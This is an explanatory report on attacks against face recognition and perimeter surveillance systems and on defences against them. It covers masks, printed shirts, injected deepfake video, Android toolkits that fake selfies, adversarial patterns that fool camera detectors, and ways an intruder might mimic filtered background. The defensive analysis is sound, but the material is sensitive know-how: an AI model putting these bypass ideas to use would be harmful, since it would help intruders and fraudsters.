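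Liveness software can miss an unfamiliar fake because its training included nothing similar, which is also why DARPA's system missed somersaulting Marines. If every fake in the training data is a photograph on a screen, the software may learn to look for the screen's pixels, which a mask does not have.

A detector can also fail because a new camera or different lighting shifts all its scores. Suppose it gives real faces scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and fakes scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.45. At another site, a grainier camera raises every score by 0.4, so real faces score 0.5 to 0.7 and fakes 1.0 to 1.3. The detector still separates them perfectly, but at the old threshold it rejects every honest user. The site can fix this by measuring its own employees' scores and moving the threshold to just above 0.7. Moving the threshold would not help if the detector gave an unfamiliar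 mask the same score as a real face.

### Thirty-two pretrained models and four collections

One hope was that foundation models would cope better. These are large models trained on millions of varied images, which engineers then adapt to a task. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, a 2026 study by Lorenz, George and Marcel at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, tested this on four public collections of real faces, printed photographs and replayed videos. It measured the average of APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for a detector that either guesses or rejects everybody.

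Lorenz and colleagues first gave nine vision-language models the same instruction to rate each picture's authenticity from 0 to 1. The models' average errors ranged from 35% to 50%. One model had an error of 50.0% on all four collections, the same as a detector that gives every picture the same verdict. The best model had an error of 14.4% on one collection but 48.8% on another. All nine were compressed open models, and the researchers tried only one wording, so stronger models or better instructions might do better.

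Training made a large difference. Lorenz and colleagues took the image-processing parts of 32 models and trained each on one collection at a time, adjusting fewer than 1% of the weights. On new pictures from the same collection, the average error ranged from 0.3% to 5.2% and was below 2% for most models. On the other three collections, it ranged from 19.8% to 42.6%. The table shows three of these models and two specialist detectors.

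| Model | Error on the same collection | Error on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, a small general model | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, image part | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| InternViT-6B, about 60 times the size of the CLIP model | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| FLIP-MCL, a specialist detector | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepPixBiS, an older specialist detector | 3.4% | 43.1% |

A buyer who saw only the middle column would think InternViT-6B almost as good as the small CLIP model.

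To find the cause, Lorenz and colleagues plotted how three of the best adapted models represented the pictures internally. The pictures clustered by the collection they came from, not by whether the face was real. Training had improved the separation of real and fake faces within each collection but had not produced one boundary that worked for all of them.

Larger models did not solve this. Models pretrained on 14 million images or fewer all ranked in the lower half on unfamiliar collections, but beyond about 100 million images, more pretraining data did not consistently improve results. The choice of training collection mattered more. The small CLIP model's average error on the other collections was about 10% after training on one of the four and about 33% after training on another.

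Commercial products may do better, because their makers can train on many collections at once. Each model in the study also kept the threshold from its training collection, so a site may be able to correct part of the error by adjusting the threshold.

### A contest with 54 kinds of fake

A public challenge in 2025 gave developers more variety to train on. *UniAttackData+*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, describes the challenge's collection of 18,250 real and 679,097 fake videos, based on 2,875 people. The fakes covered 14 physical kinds, such as prints, screens and masks, and 40 digital kinds, such as swapped faces, fully generated faces and adversarial examples. Teams trained their detectors on simpler kinds, and the organisers tested them on more advanced ones. Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final.

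The winners, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had an average error of 0.144%, and the runners-up had 0.178%. Six of the 12 finalists had errors above 11%, and the last-placed team had 32.81%. Both leading teams adapted a pretrained model that links images with text. The winners added a network that learned the textures image generators leave behind, and the runners-up generated extra fakes for training. Ma and colleagues concluded that pretrained models with light adaptation work best. The Idiap results suggest that this approach may not be enough when the pictures come from a different collection.

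The third-placed team's error of 0.53% would not apply to a door reader, which has to judge each person as they arrive. The team's method examined all the test pictures together, found a group that resembled known real faces, and labelled the 100 nearest as real.

The organisers also published an equal error rate for each team, and these figures were much higher, at 6.22% for the winners and 48.6% for the third-placed team. They cannot come from the same scores on the same videos as the average errors. The winners' average of 0.144% means that neither of their two error rates exceeds 0.288%, and the equal error rate is never higher than the larger of the two. The higher figures probably come from the development videos. If so, the winners' error changed about fortyfold between two sets of videos from the same project, and 0.144% is a poor guide to the error at a real site.

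Digital fakes made up 92% of the fakes in the collection, and the published results do not report physical fakes separately. If the final test had the same mix, the winning system could have missed up to 3.5% of physical fakes and still achieved its score. A door camera on a protected cable will mostly face physical fakes, so its owner would need a separate figure for those.

### Fabric masks and printed shirts

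Benchmark.pl reported in September 2026 on printed fabric masks, which are cheaper and easier to obtain than silicone ones. In forskning.no's *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), an article produced and paid for by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Professor Raghavendra Ramachandra warned that lifelike masks could fool anything from phones to entry systems.

Ramachandra and colleagues in Norway and India had already published a test of such masks. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) used a phone in an office to record 25 people wearing 28 masks and 100 people showing their own faces. They ran the pictures through five published detectors that had not been trained on this kind of mask.

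The detectors' equal error rates ranged from 1.95% to 17.4% when people wore the masks over their faces, and from 4.4% to 28.4% when they wore them on the back of the head. At its equal error rate, the best detector missed about one in 50 pictures of a mask worn over the face and rejected about one in 50 real pictures. Manasa and colleagues tested four versions of each detector, trained on different combinations of collections. The weakest detector's results varied the most, with a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points, more than their average.

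These results are more reassuring than the headlines, at least for a site with a good detector. The study also did not test whether a face reader would match the wearer to the person on the mask, so it does not show that such a mask would open a lock.

Other kinds of fake have passed that comparison. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which face recognition accepted most printed photographs and replayed videos, usually more than 90%. Systems that were better at recognising real people also seemed more likely to accept copies. But in another test, two commercial systems stopped custom silicone masks of eight people when their match threshold was set to let through one stranger in 10,000. A strict threshold may therefore help against masks, but it would also reject more employees.

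The same research group, from the Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences, also tested shirts printed with faces. Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* reports that three common face-detection programs found the printed face in more than 99% of pictures. If the wearer's own face was hidden, a recognition system would probably try to match the printed one instead.

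The researchers' defence compares the position of each face with that of the body. It made no errors on more than 1,600 pictures of shirts and 152 genuine pictures, although 152 are too few to rule out a false rejection rate of about 2%. The check relies on human anatomy rather than the look of a particular fake, so a better print would not defeat it. It does not stop masks, because a mask sits where a face should be.

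### Where injected video enters

Printed shirts and masks have to appear in front of a camera. In an injection attack, an attacker can instead feed a deepfake, a generated or altered video that imitates a person, directly into the system. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, who named three points where this can happen when people use their phones: in the camera feed, inside the phone or its app, and between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. Allgrove said that makers disagree about how much of this path they are responsible for. A buyer who combines products from two makers could find that neither protects the link between them.

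Even a perfect liveness check may not stop an attacker who injects an old recording of an employee looking into a camera. The recording shows a real, living person, so a check that examines only the picture should accept it, and the face comparison will then succeed too. To stop the attack, the system has to establish that its own camera took the picture just now.

Tools for such attacks are already circulating. In *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, Okunytė (2026) reported on one that passes off fake pictures as a phone's live camera feed during "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks make on new customers.

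### Proving that a picture is authentic and recent

An authenticated camera lets the door controller detect injected video. When someone approaches the door, the controller sends the camera a random number that it has not used before. For each frame, the camera uses a secret key to compute a code from the picture, the random number and a frame counter. The controller discards any frame whose code is wrong. Yesterday's recording fails because its codes depend on yesterday's random number, and an altered frame fails because nobody without the key can compute the right code for it. Alarm lines with a signal that never repeats use the same idea.

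This defence assumes that the key stays secret and that nobody has tampered with the camera's software. It protects the pictures only until the controller checks the codes. An attacker who has taken over the controller can open the door without sending any picture.

The camera also signs whatever it films, including a mask, so the site still needs a liveness check. Electromagnetic interference could also go undetected if it changes the picture before the camera signs it. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) treats such interference as separate from presentation attacks.

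A remote service usually has to accept whatever phone its users own. It can ask for a device integrity check, in which secure hardware in the phone uses its own key to confirm that the operating system and the app are unmodified. The check works only if attackers cannot extract or misuse that key, and if the false data enter somewhere the check covers. An unmodified phone may still pass if someone feeds false pictures into it from outside. The service must also decide how to treat honest users with old or modified phones.

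Unpredictable challenges guard against recordings, and some also make live deepfakes harder to produce. Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher who spoke alongside Allgrove, described a challenge in which the phone's screen shows random shapes and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A live deepfake would have to add the right reflection to the eyes as soon as each shape appears.

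Such a challenge assumes that attackers cannot generate the right response in time. If a camera records 30 frames a second and a generator needs 0.2 seconds to add a reflection, the reflection will appear six frames late. A door reader with its own screen and camera can measure this lag, because the normal delay between screen and camera hardly varies. A remote service that cannot trust the phone's clock and has to allow for a slow mobile connection may accept the same lag as normal. The protection will also weaken as generators become faster.

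### Enrolment from home and a camera at the door

A site that controls its own door cameras and cables is less exposed to injection, but some organisations let people register for a pass from home. An app photographs an identity document, checks that the user is a live person, compares the user's face with the one on the document and stores the result. If the app stores the wrong person's face, the door reader will admit that person even when it works perfectly.

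Such an attack has a different aim from bank fraud. Someone who opens an account in an employee's name may need to show only the employee's face on a screen. An intruder who wants to walk through a door needs their own face stored under the employee's name, because the reader will compare them with the stored face. A forged document with the intruder's photograph could achieve this without a fake face, since the person in front of the phone is real and matches the document.

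The document check therefore matters as much as the liveness check, but results for document checks are poor. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test of seven products. Only one stayed within the limit for accepting forged documents, and only one, a different product, stayed within the limit for rejecting genuine ones.

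Attackers at home can also keep trying. An employer knows whom it has hired, so it can limit attempts by sending each person an invitation that allows only a few.

Supervised enrolment avoids the user's phone. The employee comes to the site, where a supervisor checks their document and watches while the site's own camera takes the picture. This assumes the supervisor is honest and can recognise a forged document. The camera still needs a liveness check, because the supervisor may not notice a mask. Supervision is much cheaper for an employer than for a bank with customers all over a country, because most employees have to visit the site anyway.

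### What injection tests measure

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out injection tests, which check whether a system detects false biometric data that enter just behind the sensor. Evaluators must choose both how to get data into the system and what false data to send, whereas in a presentation test they make physical fakes and show them to the sensor.

Suppose evaluators try five ways of getting in, each with four kinds of fake video, and one way works with all four while the others never work. The system has missed 4 of 20 combinations, or 20%, but an attacker who knows the way that works succeeds every time. Repeating the test may add little, because an injected file can be identical every time, whereas a mask looks slightly different at each presentation. Evaluators learn more by trying other ways in, and a buyer should ask for a separate result for each.

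According to Biometric Update, Schuckers found that in most of the public collections of fake video that developers use for training, the faces did not match the people they were supposed to imitate. One face-swapping app that Schuckers tested produced a match in every frame, while another produced video that looked convincing at a glance but matched in none. A detector that catches many fakes that don't match is stopping attacks that the face comparison would have stopped anyway.

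Evaluations in 2026 gave very different results. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported that an Idemia Public Security product blocked every injection attack in a laboratory test. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried and how varied they were.

Independent researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months on eight banking and financial apps and five biometric software kits for Android phones. Laskov (2026), in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*, reports that they found at least one way to bypass each of the 13. The laboratory got the opposite result with different products, but the two findings do not contradict each other. The researchers needed only one success per product, and they could look for weaknesses anywhere in an app, including places where a good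 injection detector would make no difference. Their result gives no success rate, so it does not show how hard the bypasses were.

Companies that sell deepfake detection have also published tests. In August 2026, Biometric Update described one by Reality Defender, in which an employee tried twice to enrol a synthetic face in another company's account protection service and succeeded both times. Two successes in two attempts support a success rate of at least 22%, with 95% confidence. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in the result, but it acknowledged that it had tested only one combination of computer and browser and had not taken over anyone's account.

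The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has tightened its face verification certificate in response to stricter government guidelines. The second level of the certificate now requires more test subjects and allows fewer false acceptances and false rejections. Buyers may also get more independent figures on generated fakes. Kimery (2026) reported in September that the Department of Homeland Security was extending its public tests to cover them, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*.

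## 2025 and 2026: Perimeters that combine sensors and judge motion

A face reader uses a few seconds of close-range video. Perimeter sensors watch a larger area for as long as someone is in it, so an intruder who evades detection once has to keep evading it. Most experiments on deceiving cameras have tested only single frames. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, reviewed this research and concluded that such results are a poor guide to what would happen at a working site.

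### From one frame to a whole crossing

A surveillance system usually runs a detector on each frame and passes the results to a tracker, which links detections that could belong to the same moving person and predicts where that person will appear next. If the detector misses someone for a few frames and then finds them near the predicted place, the tracker continues the same track. The site can set its alarm to respond to tracks instead of single detections.

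Someone walking at an ordinary pace takes nearly half a minute to cross a strip 40 metres wide, so even a system that examines one frame a second gets about 30 looks. Suppose an intruder carries a pattern that leaves the detector a 26% chance of finding them in each frame, as in the edited photographs of Thys and colleagues. Suppose also that a swaying branch looks like a person in 1% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chances of an alarm are:

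| Detections needed in 30 frames | Intruder sets off the alarm | Branch sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 26% |
| Three | 99.2% | 0.3% |

Requiring three detections removes nearly all the branch's alarms and lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point. On these assumptions, a pattern that hides someone in three frames out of four would hardly help them cross undetected.

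But successive frames are not independent. If the pattern always worked either for the whole crossing or not at all, the intruder would get past 74% of the time, however many frames the system examined. Real sites lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and testers can't tell where from a per-frame success rate. They have to record whole crossings and count those that raised no alarm.

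Dela Cruz and colleagues also describe attacks on the way a tracker links detections, which can make it confuse two people or follow something that does not exist. If a site tracks an employee from the gate and treats that track as authorised, confusing the employee with a stranger could give the stranger that authorisation. False tracks take up operators' time, and enough of them would cause the cry-wolf effect.

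Results for attacks and defences may not carry over from one camera to another either, because lenses and image processing change the colours and detail that reach the recogniser. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera changes or people appear at a different size. They arrange tests in five stages: edited images, laboratory trials, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal cameras. Most papers cover only the early stages, so a buyer has little evidence of how well either an attack or a defence would work at a real fence.

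### Two sensors and one deception

Many perimeters have a thermal camera alongside a visible-light one to provide coverage at night. A printed pattern designed only for visible light may have no effect on a thermal image. However, researchers have caused errors in thermal detectors too, and since 2023 they have shown that a single object can affect both kinds of camera. A design from 2026 takes effect only when the wearer activates it, so a guard watching that person beforehand might see nothing unusual. Other experiments have produced false or missing detections in radar and in lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

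Any type of sensor can fail, so designers need to know how many sensors one deception can defeat at once. The calculations behind sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' reports into one decision, depend on that number.

As with the paired fence sensors discussed earlier, two independent sensors that each detect 90% of intruders detect 99% if either one can raise the alarm and 81% if both must respond. The effect on nuisance alarms is the opposite. Let each sensor produce 20 a day at random times, and count two alarms as agreeing if they fall in the same minute. When either sensor is enough, the guards get almost 40 nuisance alarms a day. When both must agree, they get

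20 × 20 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.28

a day, or about two a week, because a day has 1,440 minutes. A third sensor of the same quality allows another rule, under which any two of the three must agree.

| | Either of two | Both of two | Any two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance alarms a day | about 40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Intruders detected, no deception | 99% | 81% | 97% |
| Detected if a deception defeats one sensor | 90% | 0% | 81% |
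| Detected if it defeats two sensors | 0% if both sensors fail | 0% | 0% |

The last rule detects nearly as many intruders as the first and produces about a fiftieth of the nuisance alarms. But it fails if one deception defeats two sensors. At a site with a visible-light camera, a thermal camera and a radar, an object that hides someone from both cameras leaves only the radar, which cannot raise the alarm alone.

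Most deceptions work only some of the time. If a deception defeats both sensors of a pair in 30% of attempts and has no effect in the rest, a single sensor detects 0.7 × 90% = 63% of intruders, and a pair in which either sensor can raise the alarm detects 0.7 × 99% ≈ 69%. The second sensor then reduces missed intruders from 37% to 31%, compared with a reduction from 10% to 1% without the deception.

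Weather can invalidate the calculation in the same way. If half of each sensor's 20 nuisance alarms come in the same hour of heavy rain, that hour produces 10 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 chance agreements, about six times the previous total for the whole day. Paired sensors should therefore be prone to nuisance alarms from different causes.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a possible sign of an attack. This is sensible, but the system needs a way to judge which disagreements matter. If it alerted guards to every one, either sensor could again raise the alarm on its own, with 40 nuisance alarms a day.

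### Alarming on deliberate movement

Sandia National Laboratories and a small company, Management Sciences, have developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), an algorithm that uses movement to judge whether sensor reports come from an intruder. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) explains how DMA combines reports from sensors such as radar, lidar and thermal cameras with video-analysis software. During one brief rain shower, a radar display showed about 100 nuisance alarms and one real alarm, which an operator could not realistically have picked out. But rain produces reports scattered over the whole area, while a person walking towards the fence produces a series of reports that move closer to it.

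DMA groups reports that are close together in place and time and links the groups into tracks. When a report could belong to more than one track, the algorithm keeps several possible explanations until later reports support one. It then examines each track's position, direction and speed and raises an alarm only if the track shows deliberate movement towards the site. A camera turns to the spot so an operator can see what is there.

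According to Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, the algorithm also chooses when it needs detections from several sensors and when one is enough. For example, a camera pointing into the sun may miss an intruder whom a radar detects, so a system that required detections from both would miss the intruder too.

In a trial of 95 drone flights, Sandia compared three radars working alone with the same radars combined through DMA with a receiver that picks up drones' radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25% of the drones and produced no nuisance alarms. The third column below is calculated from the independence formula and does not appear in Russell's slides.

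| Radar | Detected by radar alone | Expected if either sensor is enough | Detected with DMA | Nuisance alarms a day, radar alone | Nuisance alarms a day, with DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 42% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
| B | 54% | 66% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

Detection rose about as much as it would if either sensor could raise the alarm, while nuisance alarms fell by more than 90%. A simple rule for combining two sensors cannot do both, but DMA also used how the reports moved over time to remove most nuisance alarms. With only 95 flights, each detection rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, so the close match with the formula is partly luck.

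### What the perimeter trials measured

*Topical Report for DMA* (Horowitz, 2026) summarises the goals that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance sets for perimeter systems at US nuclear plants. A system should detect a person weighing 35 kg or more who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter, with a probability of at least 90% at 95% confidence. It should also produce no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. The NRC counts an alarm as false if nobody can find a cause, and as a nuisance if the cause is known and harmless.

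Zones are normally no longer than 100 metres, so a three-kilometre fence could have 30 false alarms and 30 nuisance alarms a day. The limit that Aragon and colleagues give as typical for outdoor sensors would allow 90 nuisance alarms a day on the same fence.

A site can show 90% detection with 30 successes in 30 tests. Alternatively, it can test each segment once a week at its most vulnerable place, and it needs no further performance tests if the sensor succeeds in 50 of the year's 52 weekly tests. That result supports a detection rate of only about 88%, slightly below the 90% goal, but a sensor that does this well at its weakest places probably does better elsewhere.

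DMA's best-documented trial took place on rough ground outside a fence. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) reports that the system detected all 140 attempts, 35 each by people walking slowly, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their stomachs. These results support a detection rate of at least 92% for each way of moving. The system used radar and video but not yet lidar, so the trial does not measure the performance of the newer combination of sensors.

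In the same trial, Sandia recorded nuisance alarms for 28 hours. The radar produced 15,388 and the video software 143,211, while DMA produced none. Russell suspected a faulty camera or a tower that moved in the wind, either of which may have inflated the video figure.

Twenty-eight hours is also a short time to measure a low rate. If nuisance alarms occur at random at an average of r a day, the chance of none in 28 hours (1.17 days) is e^(−1.17r), which falls to 5% when r is about 2.6. The trial therefore could not rule out a rate of 2.6 a day, more than twice the NRC's goal. Supporting a rate below one a day would take three days without an alarm, and longer if the weather changed. Russell called it "premature" to specify the rate.

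A longer test, run over six months in 2015, gave better evidence. Radar and video between two fences produced more than 150,000 nuisance alarms, while DMA produced one, according to Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*. In pilots at two working nuclear plants in 2022, DMA raised no alarms from weather, but at one plant it fell short of US Department of Energy requirements on wildlife alarms and on part of the detection tests.

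Wildlife is a harder problem for this method than rain. A deer crossing a field moves as purposefully as a person, so a rule about deliberate movement cannot be expected to exclude it. In Russell (2023), *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, animals caused all 20 nuisance alarms in a single test zone over about 24 days. That average of about 0.8 a day is within the NRC's goal for one zone.

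Sandia then placed sensors around a simulated small-reactor site. Russell's 2026 slides list 576 tests (the 2023 slides had listed 732): 408 approaches straight across the boundary, 120 at corners and 48 on diagonals. They report that detection exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements. The programme also included several intruders approaching at once, because a system that follows one person well may lose track of four.

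The evidence on nuisance alarms at this site was weaker. The radar recorded some 10 million alarm points in about 60 days. In his 2023 slides, Russell estimated that DMA would produce no nuisance alarms from two batches of these data, which totalled about 1.6 million points. Because the estimate used only part of the data, it cannot replace a count of the alarms guards would have received over the whole period.

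In some tests, Sandia dragged a metal sphere along the ground to simulate a crawling intruder. The sphere reflects less radar than Russell estimates a crawling person would, so it is a demanding test for a radar. It is much less useful for testing a thermal camera because it has neither the shape nor the heat of a body. Testers also used adults as intruders because, according to Russell, it is difficult to find people who weigh 35 kg for the role.

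### When an intruder resembles the background

*Deliberate Motion Analytics* (Blemel, 2024) lists filtering out events that do not indicate an intruder as one of DMA's steps. Any such filter creates the problem that mimicry theory describes, because a person may be able to reach the site by behaving like something the filter discards. Guards never see the discarded events, so they cannot correct the mistake.

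A simplified calculation, with invented figures that do not describe DMA's settings, shows how this could happen in a system that adds up evidence along a track. The odds that a new track comes from an intruder start at 1 to 100,000, and the system raises an alarm when they reach 10 to 1. Each report is five times as likely to come from an intruder as from the background, so it multiplies the odds by five. After eight reports the odds are about 4 to 1, and the ninth raises them to about 20 to 1 and sets off the alarm.

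If the intruder looks more like the background, so that each report is only twice as likely to come from a person as from the background, the alarm takes 20 reports. At one report a second, the guards lose 11 seconds. If the intruder looks exactly like the background, each report is equally likely to come from either, so the odds never change and the alarm never sounds, however long the person stays in view.

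A second type of sensor makes it harder for an intruder to blend completely into the background, because the intruder has to do so for both sensors at once. Russell makes a similar argument for DMA, that one sensor may cover another's limitation. But as with the fusion arithmetic, the benefit shrinks if a single trick works on both.

The 140 successful detections on rough ground provide little evidence about this risk. The tests measured how well the system detects people who walk, run or crawl, and someone who had studied the filter might do something else.

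Checking the discarded data afterwards would not help much either. In the 28-hour trial, the two sensors produced about 158,600 reports that the system did not turn into alarms. If an intruder had caused ten of them, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the ten. Operators learn more by having people who know how the filter works try to get past it.

The site can also filter less. Twenty wildlife alarms in 24 days are few enough for an operator to check each one on camera. Removing them with a stricter rule would save less than a minute or two of work a day and might give intruders a new disguise. A few sensors whose alarms bypass the filter, for example on the doors of the most important building, would provide another check.

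### The assessment that the NRC requested

Sandia discussed its test results with the NRC in July 2024. The NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed.

Russell's plan of September 2025 describes how Sandia intended to do this. Sandia would first run a short series of ordinary crossings to confirm that the sensors and software worked. Its security specialists and the algorithm's developers would then think of ways to get through undetected, try them, and use what they learned to think of more. After that, teams from other agencies would do the same for about a month. The plan marks the NRC's own specialists as essential, because the NRC had asked for the assessment, and the other groups as "nice to have".

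Each team would first learn how the sensors and the algorithm worked, so the exercise would test DMA against adaptive attackers, which the earlier trials did not. For each successful attempt, the testers would work out whether a sensor or the algorithm had failed, since the remedy differs. If the developers changed the software, Sandia would repeat the ordinary crossings to check that the change had not worsened normal detection or increased nuisance alarms.

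The plan covers only physical approaches. Sandia postponed a separate assessment of attacks on the software because the developers still had to rewrite the code to make it more robust. Russell's 2026 slides give September 2028 as the expected date for a commercial version.

The slides gave June 2026 as the target for completing the vulnerability assessment. On 22 August 2026, the list of reports on the Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program's *Physical Security* page included the plan but no results. The programme may have finished the work without publishing it, so the missing report is not evidence that DMA passed, failed or was late.

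Even a finished report may never become public in full. Russell expected the main report to be controlled information, with a classified appendix if the teams found vulnerabilities. Under the plan, a result such as "test 14, not detected" would not be classified, but adding a description of what the person did might make it classified. Sandia could therefore publish how many attempts succeeded without explaining how. Those counts would need careful interpretation, because the system's failure rate would be higher if teams kept repeating a successful trick than if they tried it once and moved on.

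Secrecy also complicates repairs. Management Sciences wrote the code, but its staff have no security clearances, so Sandia may not be allowed to tell them exactly what to fix. Russell left this for classification officials to resolve.

The result matters because plants want to use DMA to save money. Sandia estimates that a perimeter using DMA would cost 40% less than a traditional one, with one fence instead of two and no lights needed for detection. Horowitz explains that a plant licensed under the older rules would need exemptions to remove the traditional isolation zone, the cleared ground on either side of the barrier. Draft NRC guidance would also require both the plant and a qualified independent body to test a new kind of system before the NRC considered it.

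These rules may change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes replacing many detailed requirements with performance standards. It estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken protection against terrorists.

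A performance standard can be as strict as a detailed rule, but only if the tests include intruders who try to deceive the system. A rule that requires two fences gives some protection even when the tests are poor. If a plant removes one fence because its software detects people well, an undetected intruder has one less obstacle to cross.

### Protection when recognition fails

The NRC's rules for newer types of plant, in the eCFR (the online US federal regulations), list detecting an intrusion and assessing its cause as separate capabilities. Neither helps if the recogniser misses the intruder, so a site also needs measures that work against someone no software has detected.

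A barrier delays everyone, whatever they look like to a camera. Suppose guards need five minutes to arrive, and an intruder who has crossed the fence needs three minutes to reach a storeroom. Even an immediate alarm at the fence comes too late. If the owner fits a door that takes four minutes to break through, the intruder needs seven minutes, and the guards arrive two minutes before the intruder gets in.

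This still depends on the fence sensors. If they miss the intruder and a vibration sensor on the door gives the first alarm, the guards have only four minutes. A door that holds for six minutes would stop this intruder even if the whole perimeter system failed, provided the vibration sensor worked. The strongest barrier should therefore be close to what the site protects and have its own sensor, whose alarms the perimeter software does not filter.

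A second credential at an entrance limits what a successful impersonation can achieve. If 6.5% of attempts with a certain mask get past a face reader, as in the earlier example, and one such intruder in ten also has the right employee's card and PIN, then 0.65% of attempts succeed. The card also limits the comparison to one employee's face, whereas a reader that searches all enrolled faces could match the intruder to any of hundreds.

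The card check and the face check are independent only if an intruder has to defeat them separately. An employee who lends an intruder a card and helps with the disguise defeats both, and an intruder who follows an employee through the open door avoids both. To stop people from following employees in, the site needs a turnstile or a small lobby that admits one person at a time, however good its face recognition becomes.

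In a human challenge, someone asks a stranger who they are and why they are there, then checks the answer with a person who should know. This uses different information from a camera. A high-visibility vest may make an intruder look like a contractor, but it does not add a job to the maintenance schedule or convince the manager who is phoned that one exists. If Y-12 had required every maintenance crew to be announced, the guards who heard hammering would have had a reason to go and look.

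US nuclear plants already combine several such measures. Horowitz lists searches of people, vehicles and materials, escorts for visitors, and a person in a bullet-resisting structure who controls the last access point. An intruder who has deceived every earlier check, or persuaded a colleague to skip one, still cannot open the final barrier unless this guard acts. A plant that adopts DMA would still have to show how it performs the functions Horowitz lists.

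When an inspection finds a security problem at a plant, the NRC makes sure the plant provides equivalent protection, such as additional armed staff or physical barriers, until it fixes the problem. The same practice would suit a recogniser with a newly discovered weakness. Posting a guard at the affected door is expensive, but the owner can do it the same day, whereas gathering new training data and running tests may take months.

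Only an exercise with all the layers in place can show whether they work together. The NRC requires mock attacks on a plant's entire security, in which the attackers can exploit a slow radio call or an unlocked door as readily as a weak sensor. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that plant operators would lead these drills, with the NRC observing, and that NRC-led drills would end by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators know their plants' weak points better than visiting inspectors do, but they also have a financial interest in passing. The new drills' value will therefore depend on whether the people playing the intruders are free to use the operators' knowledge.
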